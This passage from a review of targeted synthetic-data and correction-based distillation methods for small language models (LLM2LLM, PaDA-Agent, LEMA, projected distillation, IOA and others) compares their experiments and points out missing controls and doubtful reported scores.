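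On CaseHOLD, the student failed about 69 of the 100 seed questions, so there were more wrong answers to choose from. The single-round version had more new questions than the control but scored lower, at 59.9% against 63.4%. LLM2LLM has an advantage only when it runs for ten rounds.

Ten rounds allow the teacher to follow the student's progress. On GSM8K the average fell to about 47 new questions a round, so in later rounds the teacher concentrated on what the student still couldn't do. But with repeated rounds, the teacher also writes one question per request instead of five, which may make the questions more varied, and the researchers have ten students to choose from. For GSM8K and TREC, they chose the best student by its score on the test questions, which inflates the results of any method that gets ten attempts.

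The missing control would also run for ten rounds, and the teacher would write the same number of questions in each round, but from randomly chosen seed questions. Without this control, we can't attribute the 5.6-point gain on GSM8K to knowing which questions the student failed.

The choice of teacher mattered at least as much. With 74 seed questions from GSM8K, the student reached 11.8% when Llama-2-70B wrote the new questions and 19.8% when GPT-4-Turbo did. Llama-2-70B tended to keep the original sentences and change little besides names and numbers.

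Another ablation showed a problem with testing a student on its own training questions. When each round continued training the previous student instead of a fresh copy, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.8% to 14.7%. The teacher wrote 230 questions instead of 471, because the student failed fewer of the seed questions. The student had probably memorised many of them, so the teacher saw fewer of its weaknesses.

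### Looking for patterns in the failures

Some later methods give the teacher more information. In Ying and colleagues' method, GPT-4 reads each wrong answer, identifies the error and writes training examples to correct it. One variant also gives GPT-4 three similar questions that the student answered correctly.

Over three rounds, this raised Mistral-7B's average score on seven tests from 45.4% to about 55%. The same number of untargeted examples from GPT-4 raised it to 52.6%, about three-quarters of that gain. Llama 3 8B started at 67.7% and gained less than one point, while untargeted examples lowered its score slightly. The comparison with untargeted examples shows that targeting the student's errors helped somewhat, but not whether GPT-4 needed to read the wrong answers or only to know which questions the student got wrong.

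In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025) look for weaknesses that many failures share. Their system, PaDA-Agent, tests the student on a separate validation set, so memorising the training questions doesn't help. A language model suggests a likely cause for each of 50 failures, and a clustering program sorts these explanations by meaning into two to ten groups. The language model then describes what each group has in common and drafts a plan for new training examples.

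The model carries out a plan by rewriting randomly chosen training questions. The validation questions never enter the training set. PaDA-Agent also writes examples from the student's individual errors on the training set, and a different model sends poor examples back with comments.

The student was Llama 3.2 1B, and Llama 3.3 70B analysed the failures and wrote the examples. The comparison included both AugGPT and learning from single errors in the style of Ying and colleagues, with the same amount of new data and the same number of rounds. Averaging the scores on four tests of science, mathematics, common sense and reading gives:

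| Real training examples | Fine-tuning only | Untargeted | Single errors | Patterns and single errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| 600 | 39.5 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 49.9 |

PaDA-Agent has the best average at every size, but the untargeted examples did better on a set of programming problems, with 18.8% against 12.5%. The researchers used those problems only at the smallest size.

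Song and colleagues report an average improvement of 32% over fine-tuning alone with 1,000 examples. This figure averages the relative gains on four tests, and HellaSwag accounts for 28 of the 32 points. In HellaSwag, the student picks the most sensible of four continuations of a text. Its accuracy rose from 24.2% with fine-tuning alone to 51.2% with their method. Guessing would get 25%, so fine-tuning alone had taught the student nothing useful about the task.

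It is less clear how much the patterns themselves contribute. Removing them lowered the score on HellaSwag by 3.8 points but on the science test by only 0.3, which is one or two questions out of 500. Removing the examples based on single training errors lowered the scores by 2.7 and 1.8 points. Unlike the single-error method, PaDA-Agent also used failures on unseen questions and a second model to check the new examples.

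The patterns are mostly broad, such as trouble with multi-step mathematics. They show which skills the student is weak in, but not what wrong rule it may be applying. Other systems look for weak skills more methodically, by labelling questions with the skills they require before the teacher writes anything.

### Practising what the student is unsure about

A teacher can also choose questions by how unsure the student is. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared several rules for choosing which questions a teacher should base new ones on. In each round, they used a rule to pick 1,000 questions, the teacher wrote a new question based on each, and they trained a fresh copy of the student on everything the teacher had written so far. They tested the rules on four sets of mathematics and logic problems, with a different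 small model as the student for each set.

For the same number of new questions, writing them in response to the student's progress worked better than writing them all in advance. Kessler and colleagues also confirmed an assumption behind LLM2LLM, that questions written from hard examples tend to be hard for the student too.

Prioritizing questions where the student assigns a low probability to its own answer tended to work best, and it requires no answer key. Prioritizing questions where the student assigns a low probability to the correct answer worked less well, and so did having a stronger model grade the student's answers. A teacher can therefore choose useful practice questions without determining whether the student is wrong or why.

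Industrial developers use similar methods. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay Team at Xiaomi, describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that turns images of documents into text. To find hard examples, the developers look for images that several other such models transcribe in much the same way, but that their own model transcribes differently from one attempt to the next. They compare its output with verified transcriptions to confirm the errors, and an AI agent sorts the errors into recurring types.

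For each type, the agent recreates the difficult document and makes variants that keep the difficulty, such as merged table cells or nested formulas, but change the text and appearance. The developers then train the model on a mix of old and new data and test it on hard examples they set aside before the analysis. If the errors persist, the agent can adjust the variants or return to the diagnosis. LLM2LLM has no such step because it doesn't include a diagnosis. Developers also create training data from failures when they teach models to use tools.

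Xiaomi's model scored 96.83 out of 100 on OmniDocBench, a test of document reading. The SeerRay Team's report includes ablations for other parts of the training but not for the examples that came from failures, so it doesn't show how much those examples contributed to the score.

Choosing by uncertainty can also miss consistent mistakes. If the model misreads a type of table the same way every time, Xiaomi's search for inconsistent readings will miss the error. A rule that favours low-confidence answers will likewise neglect confident mistakes. These stable errors are the most likely to come from a misconception. LLM2LLM would still catch them on its seed questions, because it checks only whether the answer is right.

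### Whether the gains last with more data

LLM2LLM's gains shrink as the seed set grows, and so can those of ordinary distillation. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 to 939,000 instruction-response pairs. They compared fine-tuning with a form of distillation in which a 70-billion-parameter teacher, trained on the same data as the student, scores a mixture of text from the dataset and the student.

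With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the 8-billion-parameter student's average on five tests from 42.6% to 44.7%. With all 939,000, the average was about the same with distillation (51.5%) as without it (51.6%). For the 3-billion-parameter student, the gain from distillation fell from 2.4 points to 0.1. For the smallest student, the difference went up and down without a clear trend.

Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest that with enough data, the student learns most of what such a teacher could teach it directly from the examples. When they substituted Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a stronger teacher with much broader training, distillation again helped by about 4 points, even with the full dataset. The benefit of distillation depends on whether the teacher can provide something that the training data doesn't.

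The finding applies only partly to LLM2LLM, because these students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than from new questions. The same researchers also tested teacher-written questions on a science test with about 1,100 real training questions. The teacher wrote 100,000 questions modelled on random examples, without using the student's mistakes, and adding them raised the smallest student's score from 38% to 70%. This is far more data than LLM2LLM uses, but it shows that untargeted questions can produce a large gain.

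No comparison in this group shows whether targeting still helps when data is plentiful. Lee and colleagues compared LLM2LLM with untargeted questions only for seed sets of 100 or fewer examples. In Song and colleagues' experiments, PaDA-Agent outperformed untargeted examples by 5.9 points with 300 real examples, 3.4 with 600 and 3.7 with 1,000, but that range is too narrow to show a trend.

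## Correcting the student's own attempt

Even when a student fails a problem, most of its working is often correct. LLM2LLM does not give the teacher the student's attempt, but two other methods, both from 2023, have the teacher correct faulty attempts. In *personalised distillation*, the student trains on corrections of programs it wrote itself. In LEMA, short for "learning from mistakes", the faulty solutions come from a mixture of models, so most of the errors a student trains on are not its own. If both methods work, a student can learn from other models' errors, though it may still learn more from its own.

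### Repairing a program that failed its tests

In *Personalised Distillation*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2023) started with about 10,000 Python tasks written by ChatGPT, each with a solution and five tests. The main students were two versions of CodeGen, an open model for writing programs, with 6 and 16 billion parameters. The student tried each task once, and a program ran the tests. If any test failed, ChatGPT received the task, its own solution, the student's program and the error. The researchers told ChatGPT to fix the program with as few changes as possible, unless it needed a complete rewrite. They kept only corrections that passed all five tests, which left about half of the failed tasks.

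Here is an invented example. The task is to return the largest even number in a list, or None if there isn't one. The student writes:

```python
def largest_even(nums):
    best = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0 and n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list [-4, -2, 3], this returns 0 instead of -2, because the search starts at 0 and no negative number can beat it. A teacher solving the task from scratch might write something quite different:

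```python
def largest_even(nums):
    evens = [n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0]
    return max(evens) if evens else None
```

A correction keeps the student's loop and changes two lines:

```python
def largest_even(nums):
    best = None
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0 and (best is None or n > best):
            best = n
    return best
```

In the basic version of the method, the student trains on the task followed by the corrected program. The training data omits the faulty program and the error message, so it doesn't show what the student did wrong.

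Chen and colleagues compared this with standard distillation on all 10,000 tasks. They also trained a student on the same failed tasks, using ChatGPT's original solutions instead of the corrections. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

| Student and test | Teacher's solutions, all 10,000 tasks | Teacher's solutions, about 3,000 failed tasks | Corrections, same failed tasks |
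|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, HumanEval | 32.4 | 31.7 | 34.6 |
| 6B, MBPP | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| 16B, HumanEval | 34.0 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| 16B, MBPP | 48.9 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

With less than a third of the data, corrections beat standard distillation in three of the four comparisons. The exception may be partly due to overlap between the training tasks and the test. ChatGPT had modelled the tasks on examples from MBPP, and GPT-3.5 judged that 18% of the MBPP test problems had a near-duplicate among the 10,000 tasks, compared with 7% to 8% for the smaller sets. Without those problems, the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.2.

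Corrections also beat the teacher's own solutions to the same tasks every time, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. Three points is only about five problems, because HumanEval has 164. But the advantage grew to between 2.4 and 12.5 points when the students had twenty attempts at each problem, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

It is less clear whether choosing the failed tasks helped. Training on the teacher's solutions to those tasks worked about as well, on average, as training on its solutions to all 10,000. A random third of the tasks might have worked just as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't train a student on one.

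### Using one student's corrections to teach another

Chen and colleagues also trained the 16-billion-parameter student on data made for the smaller one, using a version of the method with two exercises. In one, the student writes the teacher's solution to a failed task. In the other, it receives a failed program and the error message, and writes the corrected program.

| Training data for the 16B student | HumanEval | MBPP |
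|---|---|---|
| The smaller student's failures, with corrections | 33.0 | 43.2 |
| Its own failures, with the teacher's solutions | 34.7 | 47.4 |
| Its own failures, with corrections | 36.4 | 51.4 |

The larger student did much better with its own data, so the benefit of the corrections depended partly on which student they were made for. The smaller student's corrections still helped the 16B model, raising its HumanEval score from a baseline of 29.3% by about half as much as its own corrections did.

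However, the swap changes the tasks as well as which student's programs are corrected. The smaller student failed tasks that the larger one could already solve, so those tasks were less suitable for the larger one. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train each student on corrections of the other's programs, using tasks that both failed.

### Explaining the mistakes of other models

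LEMA includes the student's error in the training data. An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, collected wrong solutions from LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models. GPT-4 then identified the wrong step, explained the error and rewrote the solution from that point. The researchers discarded corrections that ended in a wrong answer, which left 12,523 for GSM8K. Before generating corrections on a large scale, they read 50 by hand and found that 46 identified the wrong step and explained it reasonably.

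One of the corrections is about a girl with three jars of marbles:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | The first jar holds 80 marbles, the second twice as many, and the third a quarter as many as the first. How many are there in total? |
| Faulty solution | Step 1: 2 × 80 = 160 in the second jar. Step 2: 80 / 4 = 20 in the third. Step 3: 160 + 20 = 180 in total. Step 4: The answer is 180. |
| What GPT-4 writes | The incorrect step is step 3. It adds only the second and third jars and leaves out the first. Corrected step 3: 80 + 160 + 20 = 260. Step 4: The answer is 260. |
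| What the student trains on | It reads the question and the faulty solution, and learns to write everything in the row above. |

The student trains on these corrections together with ordinary worked solutions. On the test it solves new problems, so the corrections help only if practice in finding errors also makes it better at solving problems.

An and colleagues trained five models and tested each on four sets of mathematics problems and one of common-sense questions. Adding the corrections to the training data raised accuracy modestly in all 25 comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.6 points. LLaMA-2-70B, for example, went from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K.

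These students also had more training data, so An and colleagues trained a control student on only the corrected solution from each correction, presented as an ordinary worked solution. Both students had about 45,000 examples covering the same questions, but the control student's examples had no errors or explanations. The student trained on full corrections did better for four of the five models, all but the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B.

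Corrections are slightly longer than ordinary solutions, so the researchers then gave the control student extra solutions to equalize the amount of text. LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without, and LLaMA-2-13B scored 65.7% and 64.2%. A gap of 1.4 points is about 18 of the 1,319 test questions. An and colleagues also used test scores to choose the best of twenty saved copies of each student, which adds some noise to a difference this small.

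Removing either the explanations or the corrected solutions from the training data lowered LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy considerably. Removing the number of the wrong step mattered less, probably because the explanation usually makes clear which step is wrong.

A student can therefore gain from corrections of mistakes it didn't make. But An and colleagues never trained a student only on corrections of its own mistakes, so their results don't show whether such corrections would have helped more.

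Mistakes may help even when nobody corrects them. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two small Flan-T5 models on correct solutions and on wrong ones by Google's PaLM 2. Each solution was labelled correct or incorrect, but the errors were not explained. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, accuracy was 5 to 6 points higher than after training on correct solutions alone. On GSM8K, the smaller model gained 4 points and the larger one only half a point. The study did not include a control trained on the same amount of text, so some of these gains may come from the extra training.

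The same researchers also tried putting mistakes in the prompt, with a less encouraging result. PaLM 2 solved a problem, read examples of its own earlier errors and considered whether it had made a similar one. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 56.3% to 65.1%, but only asking it to reconsider, without the examples, raised it to 64.3%.

### Learning to prefer the teacher's correction

*SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended LEMA's approach. Its teachers were OpenAI models such as o1-mini, and its best student was based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The student first trained on 100,000 worked solutions to which the teacher had added explanations of the difficult steps and a summary of the general method.

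In the second stage, the teacher, which had the reference solution, found the first wrong step in a faulty attempt and explained what caused the error and how to fix it. The student tried to do the same without the reference solution. *Direct preference optimisation*, a training method that raises the probability of one text relative to another, then taught the student to favour the teacher's correction over its own.

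The original model solved 55.1% of MATH, a set of competition problems. The detailed solutions raised this to 62.4%, and the corrections raised it further to 70.2%, about half of the total gain. When the finished model checked and revised its own solutions, its accuracy rose by another 5 to 6 points, while other models that did the same gained little or got worse.

The 7.8-point gain is much larger than LEMA's, but Yang and colleagues had no control student that received the same amount of extra training on the teacher's ordinary solutions. They instead compared the second stage with Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews its own work without further training. The faulty attempts came from three fine-tuned models, so *SuperCorrect* also doesn't test whether a student learns more from its own errors.

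### Information about the error or a closer answer

Personalised distillation and LEMA appear to help students in different ways. In the basic version of personalised distillation, the student is not shown its error, so it can learn only from the corrected program. It gains more from that program than from another correct one. The most obvious difference between the two is that the corrected program resembles what the student would have written. For that resemblance to hold, the attempt has to come from the student itself or a similar one.

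In LEMA's control, both students have the corrected solutions, so the extra gain comes from the faulty solutions and explanations, even though most of the mistakes are other models'. A plausible reason is that models share many errors, such as leaving a quantity out of a sum, so learning to recognise one in another model's work helps a student avoid it. An and colleagues found some support for this. Their models trained on corrections assigned less probability to faulty solutions, relative to correct ones, than models trained only on correct solutions did.

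Chen and colleagues' tests of personalised distillation suggest that information about the error helps less reliably than a corrected answer close to the student's own. Students that practised turning their failed programs into corrected ones scored 1 to 2 points lower on HumanEval than students trained only on the corrected programs, but 3 to 4 points higher on MBPP. In the version with two exercises, removing the error messages lowered the smaller student's first-attempt score by half a point on HumanEval and raised it by 2 points on MBPP. When the student could revise a failed program, the error messages helped by about a point.

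In both methods, the teacher has to find what is wrong with one attempt. It doesn't have to predict whether the student will repeat the error, so the correction works equally well for a slip and a misconception.

### How much of the attempt to change

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of training on answers close to the student's own attempts. It trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on problems they had failed in all sixteen attempts. A stronger model made the smallest change that would turn a failed attempt into a correct answer, and a program checked the result.

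In one problem, people throw 225 cents into a wishing pond and Eric takes out a quarter. Qwen3-8B added up the coins correctly but didn't subtract the quarter. The correction keeps the whole calculation, adds the missing step (225 − 25 = 200), and changes the final answer.

The student then learns to favour the inserted words over the ones they replace. It also trains on its own correct answers. After each round it tries the problems again, and the teacher corrects the new failures.

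To find out whether the size of the change matters, Deshmukh and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on hard GSM8K problems. Every target answer was correct, but some kept more of the student's attempt than others. They tested each copy on the problems it had trained on, and on 200 others to see what it had forgotten.

| Target answer | Accuracy on the hard problems | Accuracy on other problems |
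|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0% | about 95.5% |
| Smallest change to the student's attempt | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| Largest rewrite of the attempt | about 25% | 80.7% |
| Reference solution from the dataset | 48.9% | 74.4% |

Training on a medium-sized rewrite gave a result in between, at about 30% on the hard problems. Among rewrites of the student's attempt, smaller ones therefore worked better. Training on the reference solution, which isn't based on the student's attempt, worked almost as well on the hard problems as training on the smallest correction, but it made the student forget much more of what it already knew.

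The training method may partly explain the poor results of the large rewrites. It lowers the probability of whatever the teacher removed from the attempt. A small correction removes mostly the mistake, but a large rewrite also removes correct steps, so the student learns to avoid those too.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a similar drawback. When a student failed every attempt at a problem, the researchers replaced some of the attempts with correct solutions from a teacher that had received a hint. Among problems that got these solutions early, the share the student could solve reliably rose from 12% to 59%. On 371 training problems that never got a teacher solution, its accuracy was 5.1 points lower. These results come from a single training run.

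Deshmukh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer small changes. They derive a limit on how far the student's score, at its best round, can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ H × Δ × (ε + γ) + η × m × H

H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and Δ is the most harm one bad token choice can do. The term ε measures how closely such a student could ever match the corrections, and γ measures how far its training is from that best match. The last part depends on m, the average number of tokens a correction changes, and on η, which limits how much each changed token can affect the harm from later choices.

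If m stays the same, doubling the length of the answers doubles the last term. If the teacher rewrites everything, m grows with the length, so doubling the length quadruples the last term. More training can reduce γ but not the last term. The formula assumes that the same limit η holds for every token, an assumption that Deshmukh and colleagues concede may be too strong. It also gives only an upper limit, so it can't predict how well a particular student will do.

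A further experiment also suggests that a corrected answer close to the student's own attempt matters more than information about the error. When the student trained only on the corrected answers, without contrasting them with its faulty attempts, it reached 81% of the full method's accuracy on the hard problems, though results varied from run to run. Training only on the student's own rare successes gave 16%.

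A teacher can also apply the idea without writing corrections. In *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), the teacher receives an instruction to change the attempt as little as possible, then scores the student's existing tokens, as in on-policy distillation.

### Corrections of an earlier version of the student

As a student learns, it stops making some of its old errors and may start making new ones, so corrections collected before training no longer fully match its errors. Deshmukh and colleagues compared these fixed corrections with ones that the teacher renewed every round. On average across their models and tests, the student scored 37% on the hard problems with renewed corrections and about 20% with fixed ones. Its accuracy on other problems held steady with renewed corrections but fell to 60% of the original level with fixed ones.

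This comes close to testing whether the error must be the student's own, because both collections come from the same model at different times. But the renewed corrections are also more varied, and some of the damage to the student with the fixed collection probably came from reading the same answers repeatedly. A fairer comparison would renew the corrections at the same rate but take them from another student's failures.

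In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried a second round of corrections. Their smaller student's first-attempt scores rose 2.3 points on MBPP but fell 1.1 points on HumanEval. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that a fixed set of model-written corrections is often not enough to teach a model to correct itself, and that practice on corrections it generates during training works better.

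Two other methods from 2026 also start from the student's own errors but do not keep updating the corrections. Surgical Post-Training (SPOT) makes minimal changes to the student's first attempts, while Semi-On-policy Distillation (SODA) allows larger ones. Deshmukh and colleagues scored the methods on how well students learned the hard problems without forgetting others, and their own method beat both in seven of nine comparisons. On the MATH problems, however, SODA taught Qwen3-8B far more of the hard set (13.6% against 3.1%), though the model also forgot more.

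Most of these scores are for problems that the student trained on. On 127 unseen hard MATH problems, projected distillation raised accuracy from 1.3% to 5.6%, compared with 3.1% for SODA and 2.0% for SPOT. On 2,885 hard problems from other collections, it raised accuracy from 1.1% to 2.0%. The student learned something that applied to new problems, but much less than one might expect from the 56% on GSM8K. Each of these transfer results comes from one training run, using the checkpoint that scored best on the same test.

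### How strong the teacher has to be

The training data can only include corrections that the teacher can produce. On the MATH training problems, GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5's and only 8.0% of its own. An and colleagues point out that GPT-4's own errors were on harder problems, so the comparison exaggerates how much worse it is at correcting itself. They also tried GPT-3.5 as the teacher and judged nearly half of the twenty corrections they sampled to be poor.

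The student therefore gets the least help on the problems it finds hardest. On the hard GSM8K problems, Qwen3-32B at first corrected only 9.2% of Qwen3-8B's failures. Deshmukh and colleagues let the larger model revise its corrections twice, which raised the rate to 16.7% and halved the average size of the changes. The student's accuracy on those problems rose from 37% to 44%.

A frozen copy of the student could also act as the teacher when it had the right answer in its prompt. It repaired enough of the attempts to raise the student's accuracy on the hard problems from zero to 21.9%, compared with 56.0% when the stronger teacher made the repairs.

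## Finding a student's weak skills before writing lessons

A corrected answer covers one attempt at one problem. If a student fails thirty algebra problems because it can't rearrange equations, a teacher that finds this weakness can write lessons on rearranging equations instead of thirty separate corrections. PaDA-Agent looked for such patterns among failures the student had already produced. A more systematic teacher starts from a list of skills and tests the student on each one before deciding which lessons to write.

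In *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind called IOA, after its three stages: an Identifier that finds the weak skills, an Organizer that puts them in order, and an Adapter that fits the lessons to a small model. The teachers were two large reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. IOA identifies which skills a student lacks but, unlike AToM, doesn't infer the wrong rule behind the student's errors.

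### Mastery learning and the zone of proximal development

IOA borrows two ideas from research on human teaching. *Mastery learning*, which the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom set out in 1968, lets learners move on only when they have shown they know the current material. Those who fall short get extra teaching on what they missed. Bloom and colleagues put the usual pass mark at 80% to 95%.

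The *zone of proximal development*, a concept from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A pupil who easily adds 1/5 and 2/5 may be able to add 1/2 and 1/4 with a hint, but would be unable to add algebraic fractions even with one. Teaching should aim at tasks in this zone.

He and colleagues argue that examples far beyond a student's ability cause large changes to its weights that teach it little, and that half-learned skills interfere with one another. They don't claim that language models learn as people do. Their account plausibly explains why the order and difficulty of examples might matter, but they measured the student's scores, not the changes to its weights.

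### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

First, the teacher model divides a subject into 25 to 35 skills, such as linear equations or trigonometric identities. The teacher and the student then answer the same questions on each skill, and IOA calculates the gap between them:

gap = (teacher's score − student's score) / teacher's score

If the teacher scores 0.90 on linear equations and the student scores 0.54, the gap is (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.90 = 0.40. IOA counts a skill as weak when the gap exceeds 0.3, so linear equations count as a weak skill for this student.

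The gap depends on the teacher as well as the student. If the teacher scores 0.50 on a skill and the student 0.45, the gap is only 0.10, and IOA doesn't target the skill even though the student fails more than half the questions. Skipping the skill is reasonable if the same teacher has to write the lessons, but IOA therefore can't find weaknesses that the two models share.

IOA also estimates how much each skill helps with others. It compares the student's score on a later skill at two points in training, when the student has mastered the earlier skill (at least 90% of the teacher's score) and when it hasn't (below 70%):

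dependency = (score with mastery − score without mastery) / score with mastery

Suppose the student scores 0.60 on quadratic equations when it has mastered linear equations and 0.24 when it hasn't. The dependency is (0.60 − 0.24) / 0.60 = 0.60. IOA treats the earlier skill as a prerequisite when this number exceeds 0.3.

A severity score combines the gap with the average dependency of the skills that build on this one:

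severity = 0.7 × gap + 0.3 × average dependency

If linear equations also support a second skill with a dependency of 0.40, the average is 0.50 and the severity is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43. The table compares linear equations with two other made-up skills.

| Skill | Teacher | Student | Gap | Average dependency | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
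| Trigonometric identities | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Reading graphs | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.20 | n/a | Not weak |

Linear equations come first despite their smaller gap, because more depends on them. IOA then teaches only the top 20% to 30% of the weak skills.

Both measurements are rough. He and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 900 or so mathematics questions for diagnosis. If these are spread evenly over 25 to 35 skills, each skill gets five to seven questions, so a single answer can change a score by 14 to 20 percentage points. The dependency formula can show a link between two skills when the student has only improved overall. By the time a student has mastered the earlier skill, it has usually trained for longer and may have improved at everything. Its score on quadratic equations could rise from 0.24 to 0.60 even if learning linear equations didn't help.

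### Ordering the skills and adapting the lessons

The Organizer groups similar skills into stages and places every prerequisite before the skills that depend on it. The student moves to the next stage only when it reaches 90% of the teacher's score on every skill in the current one. If it falls short, the teacher writes simpler examples on the parts the student still gets wrong. According to He and colleagues, students mastered 86% to 92% of the skills without this extra help.

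To keep each stage within the zone of proximal development, IOA is supposed to limit how much harder the next stage can be. The published formula instead limits how much easier it can be, and puts no limit on how much harder. It caps the student's average score on the next stage at 15% above its average on the current one, and a higher score means an easier stage. If the student scores 0.60 now, the next stage can't have a score above 0.69, but a stage on which it scores 0.10 is allowed. This may be a mistake in the write-up and not in the program that He and colleagues ran.

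The Adapter is a set of instructions for the teacher to give a concrete comparison before a formal definition and to use small steps, small numbers, a fixed layout and plain language. In one resulting lesson, two friends have 7 apples between them and one has 1 more than the other. The lesson turns this into x + y = 7 and x − y = 1, adds the equations to get 2x = 8, and finds x = 4 and y = 3. The teacher must also check each answer, and IOA discards examples that fail the check.

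These instructions are much the same for every student. The standard prompt gives the teacher the names of the weak skills and how far behind the student is, but not the student's wrong answers. Two students with the same weak skills would get similar lessons even if only one of them made the mistake of adding denominators.

### How much each stage contributed

He et al. removed one part of IOA at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved with o1 as its teacher. MADA, in which the teacher answers each question in several styles, was the best of the eight competing methods.

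| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 37.24 | 5.79 | 22.46 |
| MADA | 52.04 | 13.15 | 33.39 |
| Full IOA | 55.79 | 15.53 | 40.64 |
| Without finding weak skills | 54.23 | 14.92 | 39.87 |
| Weak skills in random order | 51.68 | 13.77 | 40.21 |
| Without adapted lessons | 54.72 | 15.01 | 36.48 |
| Without extra lessons before moving on | 53.23 | 14.35 | 39.92 |

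In mathematics, finding the weak skills accounted for only 1.56 of the 18.55 points gained on GSM8K and 0.61 of the 9.74 points gained on MATH. Teaching the same skills in a random order lowered scores by more than twice those amounts. In programming, the adapted lessons mattered most.

The version without diagnosis is close to an untargeted control, since its lessons cover every skill. But He and colleagues don't say that the two students received the same amount of training. Teaching every skill may well take more examples than teaching the weakest few, in which case the comparison understates the value of diagnosis. The order of lessons also relies on the Identifier's estimates of which skills build on others, so some of the benefit of ordering comes from diagnosis in a broader sense.

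Two other results suggest that the exact list of skills isn't critical. When He and colleagues randomly merged some skills and split others, scores usually fell by less than 2%. Diagnosis also helped most with following instructions, even though it had moved training data away from that area. In a version of the data that included tool use, the share of instruction-following examples fell from 23% to 14%, while mathematics rose from 26% to 31% and programming from 20% to 24%. Training a student on the new mix of subjects, but with randomly chosen skills within each, would test whether identifying individual skills improved the results.

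The choice of starting questions affected the student's score on the 2024 AIME competition far more than diagnosis did. Removing diagnosis lowered the score by only 0.28 points. IOA normally writes its lessons from about 3,000 questions that He and colleagues collected. Replacing these with 3,000 questions selected from OpenThoughts3, a large public collection for training reasoning models, raised the score from 6.29% to 27.52%. Expanding their own set to 9,000 questions raised it only to 11.83%. He and colleagues didn't test removing diagnosis with the OpenThoughts3 questions, so it is unclear whether diagnosis would still help there.

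### Doubts about the IOA scores

The published scores contain patterns that are hard to explain. With o1 as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B scores exactly 4.20 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and exactly 2.10 points higher on MATH, both before training and under all nine training methods. The two Llama students also always differ by the same amounts, 3.00 points on GSM8K and 1.50 on MATH. He and colleagues report averages over five training runs, and the gaps between separately trained models should not match to the hundredth of a point under every method.

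Some results also appear twice under different names. In a comparison with newer distillation methods, one of them, ABKD, has the same scores on all nine tests as CasCoD, a different method with a different teacher. In the same comparison, IOA's scores for a 7-billion-parameter student match its scores elsewhere for a 14-billion-parameter student on eight of nine tests. A copying mistake could explain the repeated scores but not the constant differences, and the paper explains neither.

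The untrained students' scores are also surprisingly low. Llama 3.1 8B scores 37.13% on GSM8K in the study by He and colleagues, whereas Ying and colleagues measured 79.2% for the earlier Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5-3B's 37.24% is also far below the 72.4% that *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports for Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger and newer model, before any extra training. These comparisons are inexact because one model may have had more training in following instructions, and prompts and grading rules differ between studies.

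If the test marked many correct answers as wrong because of their format, the untrained student's score of 37% understates its mathematical ability, and part of the gain came from learning to present an answer. The student's score after training might even be below its true starting level. The formatting problem would affect the comparison with the untrained student more than the ablation, since every student in the ablation had been trained. But the constant differences cast doubt on the ablation scores too. He and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check. Until they do, IOA is more useful as a detailed design for skill-based teaching than as evidence of how well it works.

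### Teaching with and without the student's results

There is older but better evidence on whether a teacher should look at the student's results. *DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test bed for teacher agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly decides what training data to create. In each round, the agent receives the student's results and writes new examples, and the student trains on them and retakes the test. GPT-4o was the main teacher.

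The test bed has three environments, which differ in how they organise the student's results and what the teacher can do:

| Environment | What the teacher receives | What the teacher decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Ended | A list of the student's answers and errors | Which examples to write |
| Skill-List | The same kind of list, sorted by skill | Which examples to write |
| Skill-Tree | Results by skill, with each skill divided into subskills | Whether to add subskills or change how much data each one gets |

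A language model creates the lists of skills by labeling each question with the skill it requires and then grouping similar labels. A person can read such a list and tell the teacher to concentrate on a particular skill, which is harder to do with an unsorted list of errors.

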